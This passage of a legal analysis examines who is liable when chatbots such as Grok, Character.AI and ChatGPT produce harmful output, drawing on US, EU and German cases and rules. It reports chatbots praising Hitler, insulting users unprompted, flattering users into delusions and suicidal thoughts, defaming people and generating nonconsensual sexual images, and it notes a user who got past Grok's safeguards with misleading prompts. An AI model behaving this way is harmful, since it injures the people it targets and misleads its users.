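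On the other side, there is a good argument that a chatbot malfunctions when it writes something nobody at the company intended. Nobody at xAI chose the reply about "Cindy Steinberg" the way a game designer chooses a story or a publisher chooses a book. The Florida ruling is consistent with both views, but a court would have to choose between them in a case about hateful text.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged negligence. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Garcia alleged that the company knew the dangers and released the app anyway, which was enough at that stage. Conway didn't accept that the company had a special relationship with Sewell, like a hospital's with a patient, because it had no custody of him.

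### Google as a parts supplier

Google didn't sell Character.AI, so Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models at Google, and Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app. Conway said using similar technology that Google had made public wouldn't be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and provided specialised computing services without which the app couldn't have existed. Conway let the claim continue, along with one that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies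 distribute a defective product. The second claim relied on allegations that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models.

Google rejected this account. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

The component theory could matter a great deal to businesses that build chatbots on someone else's model. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on its customer records and unintentionally weakens the model's refusals, and the chatbot then encourages a customer to attack someone. The shop would blame the model's shallow safety training, while the developer would blame the fine-tuning. On Conway's reasoning, a developer that only published the model would be in a stronger position than one that helped the shop adapt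 it.

### Why the ruling settles so little

When a company asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Conway therefore found only that Garcia had alleged enough for the case to continue. She didn't decide whether Character.AI was defective, whether it had caused Sewell's death or whether Google had built any part of it.

Her decision also doesn't bind other judges. She was applying Florida law, and the Florida Supreme Court, which has the final word on it, hasn't decided whether a chatbot is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield note that in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal the question early. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) mentions in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The settlement, announced in January 2026, included Google, and the companies didn't disclose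 its terms. The case ended without a jury hearing the evidence or a higher court reviewing her reasoning.

Other cases may produce firmer answers. In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Grouping similar cases is an administrative step, and the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into the grouping when they take it as further evidence that courts are willing to embrace product liability arguments against AI companies. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, so the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product will start again under California law.

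The claimants in those cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. They blame a "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI built the system to please users, so it agreed with them when it shouldn't have. A chatbot that endorses a user's racist theory may be failing in much the same way. If the claimants obtain internal tests showing that OpenAI knew about the problem and had a workable fix, the same evidence could help someone injured by an extremist whom a chatbot had encouraged.

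Social media cases are further along. In March 2026, a jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had negligently designed and operated them, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the claimant. Jurors are evidently willing to blame software design for an injury. But that trial was about features that keep people using an app, not about text that the company's own software wrote.

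### Florida's two disputes with OpenAI

Lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 concern whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for a user's violence. The widow of a man killed in the shooting sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter and helped plan the attack. According to National Law Review, one of her eight claims is negligent entrustment, which normally applies to someone who hands a dangerous object, such as a car, to a person likely to misuse it.

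OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow responded in October, and the court had not yet ruled on the motion. A survivor had meanwhile filed a second federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

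OpenAI's argument about foreseeability is stronger here than Character Technologies' was in *Garcia*, because a third person chose to commit a crime. The outcome may depend on the chat logs. If the shooter asked scattered questions that would have been innocent from anyone else, it is hard to see what OpenAI should have noticed. If he described his plan and ChatGPT kept helping, the argument that OpenAI couldn't have known becomes much less plausible.

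Florida filed its own suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and alleges that it contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) lists ten claims under consumer protection law, so the state could win its case without winning the argument about strict liability.

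Much of the case so far has been about which court should hear it. It was in federal court by July, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The decision did not address whether OpenAI did anything wrong. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports.

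The request goes well beyond the money for a past injury that a jury normally awards in a product case, because the order would control what OpenAI builds next. Even if it fails, the request could influence others. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a model for other claimants and to show legislators which practices they might ban.

### Europe's new rules

On 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are divided on whether software is one. It applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. The main exception is free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

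Under the directive, however, information is not a product, and the preamble gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's highest court ruled similarly under the old law in 2021, when it held that bad advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

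A hateful reply seems to be evidence that a chatbot works badly, because the software's purpose is to produce text, whereas a newspaper only carries advice like that in the horseradish column. Many of the AI systems that the directive covers produce only information, which supports this reading. A chatbot company could still argue that the two cases are alike, and the court will probably have to decide.

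Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after release and how it interacts with other products. The claimant doesn't have to prove a reasonable alternative design, although evidence of one would help. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

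A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This exception is important for chatbots because their instructions can change several times in a week.

The directive also makes it easier to get and use evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

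- the company doesn't disclose what the court ordered
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. After July 2025, outsiders never saw everything Grok had read before its worst replies. A European claimant could ask for that material, and a company that had kept no logs would find it harder to rebut a presumption.

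The directive is much narrower about which kinds of harm count. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, property damage, loss of private data and medically recognised damage to psychological health. The preamble defines this last category as harm that affects someone's general health and could require treatment. According to the preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. National law may provide other remedies for them.

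National governments have to write these rules into their own law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* also gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for doing so. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person might be able to sue the state for the delay.

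### Would Grok's July 2025 posts qualify?

The new European rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so they don't apply to the July 2025 posts. An older chatbot stays under the old law unless the company substantially modifies it after that date, in which case it counts as a new product. Companies and claimants will probably argue over whether rewriting a system prompt is a substantial modification.

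If the same failure happened in 2027 with a newly released model, proving a defect under the European rules would be fairly easy. Recommending Hitler in reply to a question on a social network looks like an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. xAI could answer that some users had provoked Grok, but people on X often provoke each other, so a company that puts a chatbot there should expect provocation.

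An American claimant would have to decide what kind of defect to allege. The missing tests and filters suggest a design defect, and releasing new prompts in stages is a cheap alternative design. But xAI said the old instructions had reached Grok by accident. On that account, Grok departed from xAI's intended design, which is how courts define a manufacturing defect, and the claimant would not need to prove that a better design existed. xAI's explanation fits this category surprisingly well, although courts have little experience of applying it to software, where a mistake usually reaches every user at once.

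A failure-to-warn claim would be weaker. Conway explained in *Garcia* that such a claim fails under Florida law if the person didn't read the warning or already knew about the risk. Someone who finds an insult from Grok under their post may never have opened the chatbot, in which case a notice in the app would have made no difference. Strict liability can still help that person, because in Florida it protects foreseeable bystanders as well as customers.

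The injury is where most claims over the July posts would fail:

| Who might sue | What they suffered | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whom the posts insulted | Anger, fear or humiliation | Usually not compensable without a recognised injury |
| Someone who became ill after reading them | Diagnosed depression or anxiety | Proving that these posts caused it, among all the other hatred online |
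| The woman whom Grok misidentified | Damage to her reputation, perhaps harassment | Defamation law fits better than product liability |
| The victim of an attacker who had read them | Physical injury | Proving that the posts influenced the attacker |

The law can be demanding about claims for distress. The only claim Conway dismissed in *Garcia* was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. Sexually explicit comments are not enough. The messages had also gone to Sewell rather than to Garcia, his mother, who wasn't there when he received them. A Jewish user whom Grok insulted directly would have received the messages personally, but there would still be no physical contact. Many states don't require contact, but they still require extreme conduct and severe distress. Florida also generally refuses compensation for distress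 caused by negligence unless there was some physical impact or symptom.

These limits make sense because, without them, every reader of a widely shared insult could sue, and judges would have to set damages for millions of hurt feelings. But they have an odd result for a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards. The company may owe a large sum if its chatbot makes one person seriously ill but nothing if the chatbot mildly humiliates a million people, even though the total harm could be greater in the second case.

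### States can sue without an injured claimant

A state's consumer protection suit can avoid this problem because the state doesn't need to prove that the chatbot made anyone ill. It can argue that the company misled the public about its safeguards. A private person often has a harder task, even under the same kind of law. Under Florida's version, Garcia had to allege that the deception affected Sewell and caused actual damage.

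Virginia and Oregon used this approach on 23 November 2026, when they sued SpaceX, X and xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI) over sexualised images rather than hateful text. Virginia says that Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025 and that nonconsensual sexual images, mostly of women, then flooded X. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

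Virginia's complaint makes arguments about both design and honesty. On design, it alleges that the companies deliberately "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and promoted a "spicy mode" to attract users to a lagging product. It also cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent".

Virginia alleges in its complaint that X made false or misleading statements in January 2026 when it claimed to have stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Users could still make such images through a separate app and website, according to the complaint. At one point the companies also limited image generation to paying customers, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable".

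SpaceXSI replied that sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse Grok. It said that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that it acts against offending accounts and notifies the police. Rankin notes that both states' suits rely heavily on news reports. The companies' internal records could therefore strengthen or weaken the suits considerably.

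Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and for the companies to give up any profits from their conduct. The total penalty will depend on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted a few misleading announcements, SpaceXSI would owe several thousand dollars in penalties, but if it counted each affected consumer, 100,000 violations would bring the penalties to $250 million. Virginia has left the number of violations to be proven at trial.

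A state could try the same approach with hateful output. The best evidence would be xAI's promises of safeguards in May 2025, two months before those safeguards failed. The state would have to show that the promises were misleading when xAI made them, not just that xAI later broke them, and that they mattered to consumers. Musk's general boasts about Grok's truthfulness would be harder to use, because courts tend to treat vague praise as ordinary advertising.

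This approach also favors companies that promise nothing about their safeguards, because they are harder to accuse of deception. Even if the state wins, the penalties generally go to the state rather than to the people the chatbot insulted.

### New bills and old insurance policies

Legislators could remove some of these obstacles. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. As introduced, its definition of harm included mental anguish, so it could also narrow the injury gap. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

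California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, xAI could not tell a California court that Grok had acted on its own, but it could still argue that users had provoked the posts or that the posts hadn't injured anyone. Few companies would have relied on the barred defense anyway, so the law's main effect may be to save courts the time of hearing it.

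Insurers have meanwhile become more cautious. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, the part of an ordinary business policy most likely to matter when a chatbot insults someone. Some insurers sell separate policies for AI. Such an exclusion is a greater risk for a small business that puts another company's model on its website than for SpaceX, because a single uninsured judgment could bankrupt the small business.

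## Can the company say the words are not its own, or are protected speech?

A claimant who proves a defect and an injury can still lose. US law shields websites from liability for other people's words, and it protects most hateful speech, whoever publishes it. A chatbot company may rely on either rule, or argue that the user who asked for the reply is responsible. Judges have tested these defences mainly in cases about scams, sexual images and false accusations, so we are partly guessing how they would apply to hateful text.

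### Who created the reply?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, someone defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue the person who wrote it, not Meta. A Mondaq article on a Massachusetts case gives the test for this protection. The company must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from another "information content provider".

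The last condition is the difficult one for chatbots. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a company that helped write a text may count as its provider. X can use Section 230 when a user posts a racist rant, but Lawfare considers Grok's own posts on X a more complex case. When Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", no user had written those words. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, says it doesn't protect chatbots.

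The company's best reply is that the model only recombines what others have written. The statute's definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. A language model learned its phrases from other people, may be reading their posts as it answers, and usually writes because a user asked. On this view, it is like a search engine, which selects and rearranges other people's text without becoming its author. The argument is strong if a user pastes in a racist leaflet and asks for a translation, but much weaker if the model composes a new accusation, since people also learn their phrases from others and still count as authors when they write.

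A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, made a similar distinction on 24 March 2026 in two cases about Facebook adverts for fraudulent investments. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both rulings. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into finished text and images. The scammers supplied the idea, but Seeborg wrote that the tool's language was "still the creation of Meta", and he rejected the Section 230 defence. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread adverts made by scammers, and Section 230 protected the company. By the same reasoning, X would be protected when it recommends a user's hateful post, but not when Grok writes one at a user's request.

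Goldman, a law professor, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 may still cover a model that repeats existing material word for word, but not one that produces something new. Even assembling existing material can count as creation. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which a court treated the data company LiveRamp as a creator of the dossiers on people in its marketplace.

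*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Seeborg was assuming that the investors' allegations were true, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. In June he dismissed the case on other grounds, because the investors had turned their complaint into a securities fraud claim by arguing that Meta had itself made false statements, and federal law barred them from bringing such a claim under state law. Someone suing over hateful text wouldn't have that problem, but the dismissal makes it less likely that an appeals court will review what Seeborg decided about AI.

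Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 protection in the lawsuits against it, according to an observer quoted by Fortune (2025), who took this as a sign that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who is suing xAI over sexualised images, may soon force a court to decide whether it applies. In her complaint, she calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge (2026). She says Grok put her in a bikini "covered with swastikas", Fortune (2026) reported. St. Clair is Jewish, so the alleged image was hateful as well as sexual.

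No appeals court seems to have decided the question by early December 2026, and a recent ruling may delay an answer. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that companies in the western states can no longer appeal immediately when a judge refuses them Section 230 protection. They have to keep litigating first, and many would rather settle.

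Section 230 may matter less if a claimant challenges the chatbot's design rather than its words. The Massachusetts court let claims proceed over Instagram features that allegedly harmed children, reasoning that Section 230 covers only claims that treat a company as a publisher or speaker. A claimant suing over an untested software update could make the same argument.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

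The First Amendment restricts courts and legislatures, so it never stops a company from filtering its own chatbot. But it limits when a court can award damages for hateful words. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that a dead marine's father could not collect damages from church members who had picketed near the funeral with signs insulting gay people, Catholics and the military. The exceptions to this protection are narrow and include threats, defamation and incitement to imminent violence. If Grok's posts have the same protection as a picketer's sign, most claims over its insults would fail.

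Character Technologies raised a First Amendment defence in *Garcia*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, comparing its app with video games and social media, which the First Amendment covers. Judge Conway said the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. She didn't hold that they weren't speech either, and the case settled before she could return to the question.

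One argument for protection is that the developer expresses itself through the model. Writing rules for a model, as OpenAI does, takes judgement like an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if the platform left an AI tool to decide what was "hateful".

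The protected-speech argument is weak when a safeguard has failed, because the company says it never meant to publish the words. xAI called the July 2025 posts "a bug, plain and simple", so it could hardly defend them as its message. Making the argument would also undermine the company's Section 230 defence, since a reply can't easily be both the company's expression and information supplied by somebody else.

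The argument from listeners' rights avoids both problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had. A historian who asks a chatbot for an example of 1930s propaganda also has an interest in receiving the answer, even though the chatbot has no opinions to express. This may be the stronger defence, because Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights. It is also more sympathetic, because a company that fears lawsuits will make its chatbot refuse more requests like the historian's.

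Claimants can respond by suing over the chatbot's design. Suppose one claimant argues that xAI should have stopped Grok from praising Hitler, and another argues that it should have tested its update on 1% of replies first. The first claim would require a court to penalise a viewpoint, which the First Amendment makes very difficult. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a local ban on displays such as burning crosses because it singled out certain hateful ideas. The second claim does not depend on a viewpoint, since it would apply equally to a bot that had started posting people's phone numbers.

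That distinction addresses the company's conduct but does not fully address the injury. If a reader is ill because of what Grok wrote about Jews, the damages still depend on the content, even if the complaint about testing is neutral. A judge could reasonably see the design claim as a way around *Snyder*, especially if it concerns a missing hate filter rather than, say, a missing age check.

### Can the company blame the user?

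On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas for breaking its terms of service. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that xAI accuses him of using Grok to make sexual abuse images of children, and that police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says he "designed misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

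If that is true, he bears a large share of the blame. But the lawsuit concerns what he owes xAI, and it can't settle what xAI owes the people in the images. An injury can have more than one cause, and these images required both the prompts and Grok. When someone else's act contributes to an injury, US courts generally excuse the company only if that act was unforeseeable. Product law treats misuse similarly, so the maker of a chair has to expect people to stand on it.

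xAI's own figures make it hard to call misuse of Grok unforeseeable. It says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). The numbers are evidence that xAI acts against abuse, and also that it knows how common abuse is.

How much work the user had to do should matter too. A Munich court used this idea in a 2025 copyright case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operator of a language model is responsible for its output because the operator controls the process. That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. The football fans who asked Grok to be "vulgar" in March 2026 used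 very simple prompts. Someone who spends an hour disguising a request for neo-Nazi propaganda is closer to the man in xAI's lawsuit.

Terms of service give the company limited protection. They bind only people who agreed to them, so they don't bind a bystander whom Grok insults. They also mostly impose duties on users. In *Bouck*, the investors argued that Meta's rules against scam adverts were a promise to prevent them, but Seeborg disagreed. A rule against hateful content would probably not count as a promise to readers either.

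The terms do affect where a user can sue. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas for filing her case elsewhere, and a New York judge has since refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In another case over Grok's images, the claimants say xAI can't show that they accepted the terms. KQED reports that one of them opened an account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

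### German courts and the company's own statements

German judges have been more willing to decide whether a chatbot's words are the company's own. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court issued an order against xAI over a reply by Grok on X. Replying to a user about organisations that depend on public money, Grok had included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. The court held that xAI had adopted the reply as its own by presenting it on the @grok account. It added that users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. xAI had a chance to respond on whether the claim was true but submitted nothing, so the decision is short and the court had few opposing arguments to address.

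Google contested the claim in LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, decided on 28 May. Its search page shows AI Overviews, short generated answers, above the ordinary results. When someone typed the name of a Munich publisher, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious companies it had no connection with.

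The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had arranged the material in its own words, added advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a false statement isn't excused because users can check it, and that an overview everyone had to verify would be of little use. They also noted that Google's position would have left the publisher with nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

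For the same reasons, Google could not use EU law's protection for services that host other people's content. On free speech, the court accepted that a company can rely on freedom of opinion, but gave that freedom little weight when the opinion came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction. The Munich judges could balance that freedom against the publisher's reputation, whereas Conway had left open whether a chatbot's output was speech at all.

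The ruling does not make Google liable for everything its AI writes. The publisher had complained to Google before going to court, and the judges did not decide whether a duty to check begins only with such a complaint. They ordered Google to stop making the claims, an order that doesn't require proof of fault under German law, and did not award damages. Xpert.Digital reports that the order is only a preliminary injunction, and no appeal decision seems to have followed by early December.

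Four days later, another court appeared to disagree. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI answers listing cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that Google only provided the technical means to present what other websites said. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach, arguing that companies will restrict their systems too much if every generated answer counts as their own. The concern is fair, but the Berlin court was deciding a question specific to trademark law, whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the facts also differed, since the Berlin answers stayed close to the linked search results while the Munich overview contained some invented claims.

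A chatbot's hateful reply usually looks more like the Munich overview. German law also gives some people a claim over hateful text that doesn't name them. In 1979, the Federal Court of Justice held that anyone who denies the Nazi murder of the Jews insults every person of Jewish descent. Together with the Hamburg decision, this suggests that a Jewish user in Germany could get a court order against Grok for casting doubt on the Holocaust as it did in May 2025, though nobody seems to have tried.

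### Proving fault when nobody chose the words

In the United States, defamation is the most promising claim for someone a chatbot falsely accuses, but it requires proof that the defendant was at fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This normally means finding out what a writer or editor was thinking, but no writer or editor is involved in a chatbot's reply.

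*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026) indicates how a claimant might get around this. Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He had complained publicly to Google in December 2023 after its earlier chatbot, Bard, linked him to a white supremacist. Google's lawyers received further notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements, all made after those notices, the first on 14 August.

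On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case against Google. A company acts with malice only if the particular people responsible for the publication do. The court reasoned that the notices might have reached those people, who might have known the accusations were false and left the system running. Under this reasoning, malice can depend on who failed to stop the words, even if no employee chose them. Google had not raised Section 230 as a ground for dismissal.

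At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. The court accepted, for now, the chatbot's output as support for the claims that the chatbot had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. A language model can generate an exact-looking figure with no record behind it, so this output may be as false as its accusations against Starbuck. He will eventually have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence.

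OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, after the two sides exchanged evidence. According to the Delaware opinion, the Georgia judge relied partly on warnings to users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false, and the company's knowledge that its chatbot sometimes made things up wasn't enough. Google wanted the same result, but the Delaware court said it couldn't judge the effect of Google's warnings before seeing what users had been shown.

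The two cases suggest that a company is fairly safe from liability for a false statement it had no reason to expect, and much less safe once someone has reported it. After that, automation may not be an excuse. In *Bouck*, Meta said that only software had reviewed the fraudulent adverts, and Seeborg called this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its machines have scanned.

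Defamation law does little about hatred of a whole group, because the statement has to be about the claimant. The woman in the "Cindy Steinberg" screenshot would have a stronger claim if people could recognise her. As a private person, she would usually need to prove only negligence. xAI noticed the problem before it disabled Grok's replies, and that delay would be useful evidence for anyone Grok defamed in the meantime.

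### When nobody asked

When a chatbot produces hateful text that nobody requested, it weakens the defence of blaming the user more than any other. In Angus Johnston's example from July 2025, Grok started the bigotry and ignored objections, so xAI could not blame a user's request. xAI could point to other posts that Grok had read, but xAI's software selected them.

The Section 230 defence also becomes weaker, because the company loses its best examples, such as translating or summarising a text that the user supplied. The argument from listeners' rights weakens as well, since the person who asked about floods didn't want to hear about Hitler. The claim that hateful ideas are protected speech doesn't depend on a request, if a court accepts that a chatbot's output is speech. The defence that nobody at the company was at fault doesn't depend on one either. It may even be stronger for the first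 unprompted reply, when the company had no warning, but it weakens quickly as complaints arrive.

The user on X who tagged Grok and told it to be vulgar wanted the insult, but the person whose post it appeared under did not. xAI can say that the user caused the reply, accepted the company's terms and had a right to read the answer. Only the argument about causation helps xAI against the person who wrote the post.

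## What must a platform do about its own chatbot?

Someone who finds an insult from Grok under their own post may have nobody they can successfully sue. Regulators don't have to wait for an injured claimant, and in Europe they can require a large platform to look for risks in advance and fine it for not looking. The fine goes to public funds, so the insulted person benefits only if the fine leads to fewer insults.

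In a product case, the court decides whether a defect caused an injury. A regulator mostly decides whether the company took reasonable steps in advance. A platform can therefore break the rules by failing to check its chatbot, even if the chatbot behaves perfectly all year. If the company tested the chatbot properly but missed an unusual fault, it can still be in compliance when the chatbot praises Hitler. Incident-reporting duties, by contrast, begin only after something has gone wrong.

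### Assess, reduce, report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. X is one of them. These companies must address "systemic risks", meaning risks to society from how a service works or how people use it.

| Article | What the company must do | What it could mean for a chatbot that posts in public |
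|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them | Measure how often the chatbot posts hateful text, in each language |
| 35 | Reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Filter drafts, test new instructions and try them on a few replies first |
| 42 | Send the results to the regulators and later publish a version | Give the regulators an assessment of the chatbot before it starts answering strangers |

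Hateful text can count as a systemic risk in two ways. The first is as illegal content, and each country's law determines what is illegal there. The second is as harm to fundamental rights, including human dignity and freedom from discrimination. A polite argument that an ethnic group is ruining a town may be lawful everywhere in the EU, but a platform may still have to consider what happens if its chatbot makes that argument thousands of times a day.

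Much of the DSA, including its definition of content moderation, assumes that users write the text. But Article 34 covers risks from the design of the service and its "related systems", regardless of who writes the text.

The duty to assess a feature before launch would probably not have prevented the Grok failure of July 2025, because xAI says the change was accidental. Article 35 is more useful, because a regulator could treat testing every update as a reasonable measure for a chatbot with that history.

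The European Commission enforces these duties. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes the usual steps: requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the decision. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. If they can, some of the people a chatbot insults may have a claim, but they would have to show what they had lost.

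### What counts as a proper assessment?

Companies write their own risk assessments, which tempts them to conclude that everything is fine. The Commission has started to challenge their reasoning. Sarah K (2026) describes two examples in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Commission fined the Chinese shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping in its assessment and neglected the risks of its own service. In preliminary findings, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence.

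The European Commission made a similar complaint about scam adverts on 3 December 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for failing to learn from experience. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. The Commission's case rests on millions of adverts and billions of views, and the Commission doesn't have to identify anyone who lost money. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

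To meet these standards, an assessment of Grok would need figures from X's own logs. It would also have to address outside evidence, such as Grok's low score in ADL's tests, and explain what the company changed after each of the three failures in 2025. A few paragraphs about bias in language models in general would have the same weakness as Temu's report.

### Is hateful text part of the EU's Grok case?

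The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026, after the chatbot generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two investigations. In the new one, the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok's features on the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special report on those features before launching them. The other extends an investigation from December 2023 into how X recommends posts, because X had announced that it would switch to a system based on Grok.

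The second investigation may matter for hateful text because Grok's technology would help decide which posts people see on X, as well as helping to write them. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the new system replaced complex rules about toxicity with simpler signals centred on what users report. If that is right, a hateful reply that many people enjoy and few report could spread widely.

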